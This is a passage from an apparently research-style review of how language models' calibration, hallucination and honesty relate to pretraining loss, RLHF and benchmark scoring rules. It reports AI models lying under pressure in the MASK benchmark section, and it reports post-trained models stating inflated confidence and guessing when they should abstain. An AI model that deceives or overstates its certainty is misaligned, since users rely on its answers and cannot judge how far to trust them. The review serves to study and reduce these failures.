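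This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues, who measured how well models compress text written by people. Ramesh and colleagues found that, given real articles, their private models spread probability over more possible next tokens than the ordinary model did. So a model can predict human text with less certainty even though the text it generates has lower perplexity.

One likely reason for the weak link between perplexity and truth is that specific claims are harder to predict than vague ones. An exact date of birth can take up to 8.5 bits to encode if the model doesn't know it, while "she was born in a small town" takes few bits whether or not it is true. A model can therefore lower the perplexity of its output by writing in generalities or repeating familiar phrases.

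A model can also make the same false claim repeatedly. When Ramesh and colleagues had the models write about AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind, both private models described it as a video game and repeated invented details in several texts. A larger share of the repeated claims was unsupported when privacy was stricter.

The evidence has some limits. Ramesh and colleagues showed the relation in plots and used a language model to check the claims. Its judgements agreed only weakly to moderately with those of human annotators. But the annotators also found that, overall, the private model's claims were less often supported by the source.

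The results are more encouraging for short answers if we use semantic confidence, which Nakkiran and colleagues found to be well calibrated in base models. The perplexity of a single text, by contrast, combines the model's uncertainty about the facts with its uncertainty about how to word them.

### Whether the true answer is the most probable one

Giving a model several answers to the same question avoids some of the problems with comparing unrelated texts. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this with 16 models and eight sets of questions. For each question, they took the answer with the lowest length-adjusted perplexity as the model's choice. They then changed the form of the prompt, for example by shuffling the options, and checked whether the choice changed.

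The table shows the results for Pythia-12B on three of the sets. The task in Wiki-FACTOR is to identify the correct continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and Med-HALT contains medical questions.

| Questions | Lowest-perplexity answer was correct | Choice changed with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 20.3% | 19.6% |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 42.9% | 38.6% |
| Med-HALT | 28.2% | 50.1% |

The model's most probable answer was usually false on all three benchmarks, but the errors differed in kind. On Med-HALT, the model often changed its answer when the prompt changed, which suggests that it was guessing. On TruthfulQA, it gave the same answer across prompts on about 80% of questions, although only about 20% of its answers were right. We would expect this if the model had learned misconceptions from its training text.

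The 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a newer model, did better, scoring 33.0% on TruthfulQA and 50.3% on Wiki-FACTOR. It was still far from reliable on both, and all these models are old by current standards.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested methods for detecting hallucinations and found that they mostly detected whether a model's answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. A method that measures uncertainty can catch a guessed medical diagnosis, but it will miss a myth that the model repeats every time.

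### Larger models are more accurate but not more honest

A model can also have the right answer and state something else. Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests for this with 1,500 examples that put a model under pressure to contradict its own beliefs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the pressure includes requests to invent statistics, continue a draft containing falsehoods, and write disinformation.

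Ren and colleagues tested 30 models available by early 2025. Among ten leading ones, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. To check their classification of answers as lies, they followed up by asking GPT-4o, without the pressure to lie, whether it had lied. Its replies matched their classification in 83.6% of cases.

Across 27 models, the ranking by training computation closely matched the ranking by accuracy, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between training computation and honesty was −0.60, so models trained with more computation tended to lie more often.

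This negative correlation may exaggerate the difference in honesty between small and large models. Ren and colleagues count a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict, and they found that larger models hold consistent beliefs more often. Suppose a small model has consistent beliefs about 40 of 100 facts and a large one about 80. If each contradicts half of its beliefs under pressure, the small model lies about 20% of the facts and the large one about 40%, even though both lie at the same rate about facts on which they have consistent beliefs.

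The result is also weak evidence about the compression objective itself. More training computation usually means a lower loss, but Ren and colleagues didn't measure loss, and most of the models had gone through post-training. They attribute the differences in honesty mainly to developers' design choices and fine-tuning. Adding an instruction to be honest raised Llama 2 7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points without changing the model's parameters, and so without changing its ability to compress text.

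### How strong the four relations are

Lower loss on new text is strongly linked to greater knowledge of facts, at least for base models and for text similar to the test. As loss falls during training, knowledge of common subjects usually grows, but knowledge of rare ones may not, and in older models misconceptions also increased.

A true answer tends to be more probable than a false one only when the training text mostly supports it and the model has learned it. The weakest of the four relations is between truth and the perplexity of a whole model-written text. Ramesh and colleagues found no useful connection between the two.

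## What post-training does to calibration

Most of the evidence on calibration goes against the fifth premise, that post-training can't repair the faults that the compression objective builds in. Base models usually start out well calibrated, and post-training usually makes them overconfident, as with the Mistral model that Nakkiran and colleagues tested after preference training. How severe the overconfidence looks depends partly on where we measure a model's confidence.

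### Where to read a model's confidence

Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia. If the question comes with lettered options, we can check the probability of the token for "Canberra", which might be 70%. If we can't see token probabilities, we can measure semantic confidence, the share of repeated answers that name Canberra. We can also ask the model how sure it is, and it might write "95%".

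These numbers can differ because the "95%" is itself text, and log loss rewards a base model for writing the percentage that a person would have written there, whatever probability the model assigns to Canberra. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text, so they rely on stated confidence and signs such as hedging.

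Agreement among samples has a weakness of its own, because it can change with the wording of the question. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, compared asking one question six times with asking six paraphrases of it once each. The paraphrases gave a better estimate of the model's uncertainty. (Their measure was how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones, which is not the same as calibration.)

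Most studies summarise calibration in one number, the expected calibration error. They sort *N* answers into groups *B*ₘ by confidence and average the gap between each group's accuracy and its confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, and gives the other half 60% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its calibration error is 10%.

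### The early measurements

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic's base models, the largest of which had 52 billion parameters. The largest models' probabilities were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, even those from TruthfulQA, when the options had letters and the model saw them all before choosing. Calibration improved with model size and with example questions in the prompt. It got much worse when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", because the models chose that option too rarely.

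In a quick additional experiment, Kadavath and colleagues tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained from these base models with RLHF. It was badly miscalibrated, but adjusting a single number, the temperature *T*, removed most of the problem. The adjustment raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. With *T* = 2.5, probabilities of 95% and 5% become 76% and 24%. The same temperature worked on three different sets of questions, so RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the model's confidence without making it uninformative. They warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might cause miscalibration that no temperature could fix.

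OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a similar before-and-after comparison on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model's confidence generally matched its chance of being right, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Its accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions hardly changed, from 73.7% before post-training to 74.0% after, so its knowledge seems to have stayed about the same.

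Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then tested whether an assistant's stated confidence was any better calibrated. They couldn't see the token probabilities of most commercial models, so they instead sampled ten answers to each question and measured the share that agreed with the most common one. They compared this share with the probability the model gave when they asked for one along with its answer.

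| Model | TriviaQA, agreement | TriviaQA, stated | TruthfulQA, agreement | TruthfulQA, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7.8% | 2.4% | 44.5% | 35.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 14.0% | 6.8% | 45.1% | 38.9% |
| Claude 2 | 8.9% | 7.2% | 40.9% | 34.5% |
| Claude 1 | 7.4% | 4.9% | 43.2% | 44.0% |

The figures are calibration errors, so lower is better. Stated confidence usually had the lower error, and it improved further on the harder questions when the model had to list several possible answers first. With four guesses, GPT-4's error on TruthfulQA fell to 19.8%. That is still a large error, so stated confidence recovered only part of the calibration lost in RLHF. On popular misconceptions, most of these models' answers were consistent and confidently stated, but they were often wrong.

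### Why a reward distorts probabilities

Log loss gives a model the best score for matching the frequencies in the text. A reward doesn't. In RLHF, developers usually maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. For a single question, write *π*₀(*y*) for the starting model's probability of answer *y*, *π*(*y*) for the new model's, *r*(*y*) for the reward, and *β* for the strength of the penalty. The quantity to maximise is

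$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

with natural logarithms in the divergence. To find the maximum, define a new distribution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving this for *r*(*y*) and putting the result into the first formula gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta\ln Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

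The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence is zero only when *π* equals *π*\*. So the best model multiplies each starting probability by exp(*r*/*β*), then rescales so the results sum to 1.

Now suppose a type of question has two plausible answers, the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%. A calibrated base model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4. With *β* = 0.1, training raises the odds in favour of the first answer from 1.5 to 1.5 × *e*², or about 11. The model now gives the first answer 92% of the time, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

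| Penalty *β* | First answer given | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 60% | 52% |
| 1 | 65% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 54% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 58% |
| 0.05 | 99% | 60% |

Accuracy rises and calibration falls because the model always gives its best guess. This makes it right more often than a model that sometimes gives its second-best guess, but its answers no longer vary, so we can't estimate its uncertainty by asking the same question repeatedly.

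The grader here makes no errors. Its average reward is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so maximising it is the same as minimising a penalty of 1 minus that probability. This is the improper rule under which the best policy was to claim certainty. The divergence penalty only limits how far the model moves towards certainty. Kadavath and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the miscalibration of their RLHF model, saying that reinforcement learning tends to collapse predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. The argument also applies to DPO, which has the same optimum but doesn't use a separate reward model.

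The formula also suggests why a single temperature worked so well for Kadavath and colleagues. In the example, a temperature of 5.9 turns 92% back into 60%. For questions where the base model started at 80% or 95%, with rewards again equal to its probabilities, the same temperature would give 78% or 88%, respectively. A single temperature comes close to undoing the change because the answers that earned more reward were also the ones to which the base model already gave higher probability.

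Rewards don't always match the truth like this. Suppose people prefer the second answer because it is more flattering, and its reward is 0.3 higher. The first answer's probability then drops from 60% to 7%. Changing the temperature can't undo this, because it never changes which answer is more probable.

Real training doesn't quite reach the optimum, and rewards depend on style, length and many other things, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports a change in the predicted direction across different models trained on preferences.

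### Reward models that prefer confident answers

The reward discussed so far depends only on the answer. If the reward also depends on how confident the answer sounds, post-training can directly distort stated confidence.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on two models that score answers. One was a reward model built for reinforcement learning, and the other was a DPO-trained model, which can also serve as a reward model. The researchers took pairs of answers, one better and one worse, and gave each answer a random confidence score, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10), so the scores carried no information about quality.

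Given two copies of the same answer, both models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was the worse of its pair. When the better answer had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models chose the worse answer far more often than before. In the formula above, even a small preference of this kind has a large effect. If "Confidence: 9" earns 0.2 more reward than "Confidence: 5", then with *β* = 0.1 its odds relative to "Confidence: 5" rise more than sevenfold, whether or not the answer is right.

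Leng and colleagues also asked models how confident they were in their answers to multiple-choice questions about common sense. The confidence scores covered a fairly wide range before preference training and bunched near the top afterwards.

The paper describes ordinary reinforcement learning as making calibration worse, but when Llama 3 8B answered directly, its calibration error fell on four of the six test sets. On the common-sense questions, the error fell from 20.8% to 17.3% while accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4%. If a model nearly always claims to be about 95% sure, higher accuracy alone is enough to reduce its calibration error. These results are therefore stronger evidence that reward models favour confidence than that this preference always increases calibration error.

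### Calibration after each stage of training

Developers usually begin post-training with supervised fine-tuning, which still uses log loss and so might leave calibration intact. The evidence is divided.

*Know When You're Wrong* compares three kinds of further training on the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Supervised fine-tuning gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, made calibration worse. But in *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that every post-training method impaired calibration, including supervised fine-tuning. They used Olmo 2, an open model whose developers published copies from different points in post-training, and measured the average token probability of its answers to TriviaQA questions.

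The choice of examples may explain the difference. In *Know When You're Wrong*, the fine-tuning data included correct labels for the kinds of task on the test, so a model that matched the data was also calibrated on the test. The writers of general instruction data, like those of ordinary text, can't tell which facts a particular model lacks. Their answers are mostly definite, so a model that matches them learns to give definite answers even about facts it lacks.

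Tan and colleagues also tried a simple fix. They had the post-trained model write the answer, then used the base model's token probabilities for that answer as the confidence. The table gives the calibration error for each method on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, a set of factual questions.

| Post-trained model | TriviaQA, own probabilities | TriviaQA, base model's | Natural Questions, own probabilities | Natural Questions, base model's |
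|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.3% | 3.1% | 45.3% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 34.1% | 11.2% | 55.6% | 31.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 21.2% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 23.0% |

The answers are identical in each comparison, so the improvement comes entirely from which model's probabilities we use. On TriviaQA, the base models in two of the three families were close to calibrated. On Natural Questions, using the base models' probabilities roughly halved the calibration error, but it stayed above 20%. Part of the remaining error may come from averaging probabilities over tokens. Once a model has written the first part of a wrong name, the rest can be easy to predict, and those easy tokens raise the average.

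A second version of the repair suggests that post-trained models retain much of the base model's information about which answers to doubt, even though their own output probabilities don't reflect it. Tan and colleagues trained a simple linear map from the post-trained model's last internal state to the base model's, then applied the base model's output layer. This version doesn't require running the rest of the base model, yet its errors on TriviaQA were nearly as low, at 3.9%, 13.9% and 3.1%.

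### Confidence in an answer that looks like its own

Assistants differ from base models in format as well as training. Their conversations use a template that marks which parts come from the user and which from the assistant, and this format alone may make a model sound confident.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. To separate the effect of post-training from that of the chat format, they ran each base model, then its post-trained version with the same plain prompt, then the post-trained version in chat format. The results are averages over the six models, using the probabilities of the lettered options.

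| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68.1% | 6.2% |
| Post-trained, plain prompt | 71.8% | 19.3% |
| Post-trained, chat format | 72.9% | 22.0% |

Most of the damage therefore came from the training. The damage varied a lot between models. In chat format, the error of the 70-billion-parameter Llama rose from 5.7% to 10.9%, while that of the smallest Gemma rose from 6.2% to 42.1%.

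The researchers then showed each post-trained model a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either as an earlier message from the assistant or as part of the user's message. When it appeared as the assistant's, average confidence was 18 percentage points higher if the model had to give a percentage, and 27 points higher if it had to choose a phrase such as "somewhat high". Nothing else had changed, so the extra confidence can't reflect better evidence. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced overconfidence without retraining.

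Stated confidence was poorly calibrated overall in this study. In chat format, the average calibration error was 61% for stated percentages, compared with 22% for option probabilities. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but they asked only about the model's best guess, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that states fairly high confidence in every proposed answer does much worse when asked about all four.

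### Stated confidence when the model doesn't know

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, asked twelve post-trained models to answer several kinds of questions and give their confidence in each answer. On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, calibration errors ranged from 49.0% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 84.2% for GPT-4o mini. On multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, most of the large models had calibration errors of 3% to 6%.

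That contrast doesn't necessarily mean the models understood their limits in medicine. GPT-4o got 91.3% of the medical questions right, with a calibration error of 3.5%. On SimpleQA it got 21.4% right, with an error of 70.5%. If it was overconfident at every confidence level on SimpleQA, its average stated confidence there was about 92%, almost the same as on the medical questions. A model that gives 92% confidence for nearly every answer will look well calibrated on any test where it scores about 92%.

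DeepSeek-V3.2 did adjust its confidence. By the same reasoning, its average confidence on SimpleQA was at most 67%, well below its 91.8% accuracy in medicine. However, it answered only 17.6% of the SimpleQA questions correctly.

None of these twelve models is among the newest, and developers publish little about the calibration of newer ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All nine gave results on dozens of benchmarks, but none reported calibration.

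### How much rescaling can recover

Correcting a model's stated confidence can greatly reduce these errors. Wu and colleagues used a held-out set of questions to measure how accurate a model was at each level of stated confidence, then adjusted its stated confidence to match. For five models on SimpleQA, this reduced calibration errors from 61–89% to 1.5–6.0%.

But the corrected confidence was almost useless for deciding which answers to trust. Wu and colleagues also scored the models with a rule that heavily penalises confident errors and gives zero for declining to answer. An answer with 90% confidence earns 0.9 if it is right and loses 1.4 if it is wrong. Before the correction, all five models scored well below zero. Afterwards they scored between 0 and 0.03, hardly better than declining every question. GPT-4o mini is right on about 9% of SimpleQA questions, so it can become calibrated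 by giving nearly every answer a confidence of 9%. This fixes the overconfidence but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the model's original stated confidence didn't separate them either.

The same limit applies when a model reports maximum confidence on many questions. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini returned a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. A correction that uses only this number must assign the same confidence to every question a model scored at 1.0. Recalibration still worked well on average, leaving GPT-4o with a calibration error of at most 4.8% on every benchmark.

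So how easily calibration can be repaired depends on what post-training did to the probabilities. If it stretched them but kept their order, adjusting the temperature restores most of what was lost. If it pushed many different probabilities to the same value, or changed their order, the lost information has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's internal state or the base model.

### Why people don't just use the base model

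Base models are awkward to question, and their good calibration shows up mostly where ordinary users never see it. When Kadavath and colleagues asked a model whether one of its own answers was true, the probability it assigned to "true" was usually near 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding worked examples to the prompt made it reasonably calibrated.

Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage doesn't help much either. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' test, base models that did this had an average calibration error of 39%, compared with 61% for their post-trained versions in chat format and 6% for the probabilities the same base models assigned to the answer options. Training on log loss had given these models well-calibrated probabilities for answers but little ability to report them.

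Further training can supply some of that ability. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, recorded how many were right, and trained the model, again with log loss, to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly. The largest models' predictions were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but often poorly calibrated on arithmetic, code and story completion, where they were mostly underconfident. The results improved considerably when the training also included those tasks.

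### What this means for the compression objective

Base models, which are trained only on the compression objective, usually have the best-calibrated token probabilities. If that objective were the source of overconfidence, we would expect theirs to be the worst calibrated. The derivation explains why post-training can make even a perfectly calibrated base model overconfident, so we don't need to assume a hidden fault in pretraining.

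However, OpenAI reports that RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's ability to choose true answers on TruthfulQA, where the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5. This fits the earlier distinction between calibration to text and calibration to truth, since people who grade answers can mark down myths that the base model copies from its training text. Post-training therefore improved truthfulness where the text was misleading, even though it damaged calibration where the base model's probabilities had been reliable.

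Both findings count against the fifth premise. Truthfulness concerns what the model states, so it is an improvement when the model stops repeating a myth, even if RLHF only hides the misconception and leaves it in the model's parameters. The loss of calibration comes from rewarding answers without regard to confidence. Developers can choose rewards that take confidence into account, so the improvement doesn't have to come with that loss.

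## Whether guessing comes from the objective or from how answers are scored

The fifth premise is that later training can't repair what the compression objective does. If that were true, an assistant that lacked a fact would keep guessing however its developers trained it. Kalai and colleagues accept that the base stage produces guesses, but argue that assistants keep guessing because most tests reward it and developers choose models and training methods by their test scores.

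### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

In their 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who doesn't know a date expects *p* points from a guess that has probability *p* of being right and none from a blank, so she should guess even if her chance of being right is 1 in 365.

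The *Nature* version proves this for a model that is also unsure how its answer will be graded. Every grader it might face gives a point to at least one answer and nothing to "I don't know". Some answer must therefore have an expected score above zero, so abstaining is never best.

Kalai and colleagues illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
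|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5-mini on accuracy, but it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. Subtracting a point for each wrong answer would give o4-mini a score of −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini a score of −5.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right expects *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points for giving it. To make a model answer only when *p* is above some threshold *t*, the tester should set *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*), because

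$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad p > t$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3 and 90% requires 9. At 60% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.2 points if the penalty is 1, but −0.6 if the penalty is 3. Giving *t* points for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer leads to the same decisions.

Penalties for errors are an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite work on them from 1970. They propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric, so that the model can adjust to it. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the stakes, since wrongly guessing what an acronym stands for does less harm than wrongly guessing how many people a lift can carry.

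The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. If a model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer when the threshold is 75% and lose an average of 0.6 points per question.

### What popular tests reward

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests from four leaderboards. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The other two each cover a single test. SWE-bench tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge.

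Nine of the ten tests gave essentially no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain factual errors or hallucinations. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than an answer containing an invented fact.

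Other tests give credit for caution. HELM also has a safety leaderboard, which includes a test of social bias where the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. SimpleQA records abstentions separately, but Kalai and colleagues note that companies often headline only its accuracy figure.

The survey shows what the tests reward, but it doesn't measure how much the tests influence developers. Leaderboards can affect guessing only if developers choose training data, methods or finished models with the scores in mind. Kalai and colleagues say developers do this throughout development, which is plausible, but they don't test the claim.

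### Telling models how they will be scored

They tested whether different scoring would favour a simple consistency check that reduces hallucination. In February 2026 they gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they agreed, the system returned the first answer, and otherwise it returned "I don't know".

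The table shows the results when the questions didn't mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so they are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
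| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed a third to two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also removed some right ones. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question. With a one-point penalty, this improved the models' scores even without the check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Adding the check raised the scores further, to 0.30 and 0.26.

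The paper reports that with open rubrics the check helped at every penalty, including zero. At zero, the procedure was different: the model never abstained but picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two points. This means that a system can stop abstaining when the scoring rule gives it no reason to abstain, not that a model can abstain without losing right answers.

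GPT-5-mini provides the clearest evidence about the objective. When it was told that errors carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, its wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7% and its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Both conditions used the same parameters, with the same pretraining, so the compression objective can't explain why the model guessed so much more in one than in the other.

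The experiment also shows that scoring doesn't fully explain guessing. Kalai and colleagues tried penalties of 3 and 9 points, and without the check all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although it was told to answer only when it was more than 75% likely to be right. At a penalty of 9, it means that fewer than 90% were right. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. A model that overestimates its chances of being right will answer too often even if it knows the rule, and earlier studies found that post-training often causes this overconfidence.

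### Adding "I don't know" to the loss

Developers could try to discourage guessing while training the base model instead. Adding "I don't know" answers to ordinary training text wouldn't be enough, because what its writers don't know differs from what the model doesn't know. A more direct approach is to change the loss.

Suppose developers add an "I don't know" token to the vocabulary and give it partial credit. Write *q*ᵧ for the probability the model gives to the token that came next, *q*₀ for the probability it gives to "I don't know", and *r* for the credit, between 0 and 1. The new loss is

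$$-\log_2\left(q_y + r\,q_0\right)$$

A model's best guess at a birthday may have a probability *p* of being right, with the rest spread thinly over the other dates. If *p* is above *r*, the model's expected loss is lowest when it gives that date a probability of (*p* − *r*)/(1 − *r*) and "I don't know" the remainder. If *p* is below *r*, the loss is lowest when "I don't know" gets all the probability. With *r* = 0.5, a date that is 70% likely to be right gets 40%, and one that is 40% likely gets nothing. The credit therefore works like the threshold *t*.

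With this change, the loss is no longer a code length. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets credit of 0.5 for each of the 365 dates, and no code can assign a probability of one half to each of 365 alternatives. Minimising this loss can therefore make a model worse at compressing text.

The credit also applies to every token, including those that only affect wording. A model may be certain of a fact but unsure how the next sentence will word it. With *r* = 0.5, it should put all its probability on "I don't know" wherever no token has more than an even chance, which is common in ordinary prose. A lower credit would make the model abstain less often over wording, but would also allow more guesses about facts. Scoring whole answers avoids this problem, because a grader can give the same mark to every wording of an answer.

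### Rewarding accurate confidence

Many developers already score whole answers when they train models to reason. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so it encourages guessing, as an accuracy test does. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which changes this reward so that it also depends on the confidence a model states.

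The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, and then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 points and a wrong one loses 0.81. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns 0.19 and a wrong one loses 0.01.

To see what this encourages, suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right. The expected reward is

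$$p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

For any given answer, the model does best by stating a confidence of exactly *p*, the probability that the answer is right, which gives an expected reward of *p*². This reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose chances are easier to judge.

Log loss, the proper scoring rule of the base stage, can't replace the squared term because the model could then score higher by being wrong on purpose. With natural logarithms, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that suitably scaled scoring rules avoid this problem if their penalties have an upper limit, which log loss lacks.

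They trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the examples, they removed one or both paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They then tested the trained models on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets, including SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
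|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model only | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

On HotpotQA, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error but lowered accuracy by about one point. On the other datasets, it halved the base model's calibration error, while the right-or-wrong reward increased it. Most of the benefit came from the reward. When the researchers just told the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 37% to 34%.

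Damani and colleagues acknowledge that a calibration error of 21% on unfamiliar questions is still large. RLCR models also sometimes assigned high confidence to two contradictory answers. In a separate experiment on mathematics, a short stage of supervised training before RLCR gave the lowest calibration error on other subjects (18%), but accuracy on those subjects fell to 43.8%, below the base model's 47.8%.

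*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) asks a model for its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. It rewards the first estimate for matching the share of attempts that succeed, and the second for matching the result of the particular attempt. If a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts, the right confidence before it starts is 60%. Once it has an answer, that answer is either right or wrong, and the reasoning may contain signs of whether it is right.

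A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 30,000 mathematics problems had a calibration error of 2.8% on similar problems, compared with 9.2% for RLCR and 21.1% for a right-or-wrong reward. Accuracy was 78.0%, 78.6% and 78.9%, respectively. The researchers used the test problems to choose which saved copy of each model to report, so the errors may be slightly too low, but they did this for every method.

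The 7-billion-parameter model answered only about 5% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Its calibration error was 78.9% when trained with the right-or-wrong reward and 29.6% when trained with CALIBER. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its stated confidence averaged about 84% with the right-or-wrong reward and 35% with CALIBER. Calibration training on mathematics made the model much less confident about obscure facts, but it was still far too confident.

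These experiments count directly against the fifth premise. Damani and colleagues started from an ordinary base model, and changing the reward was enough to make its stated confidence fairly accurate with little loss in the accuracy of its answers. However, the experiments used models much smaller than the leading assistants, and the gains shrink on unfamiliar subjects. The trained models also still answer every question, so someone has to choose a confidence threshold below which they should abstain.

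### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among all those it fails to answer correctly:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}$$

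In autumn 2026 the rates differed widely between models. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort (the effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort.

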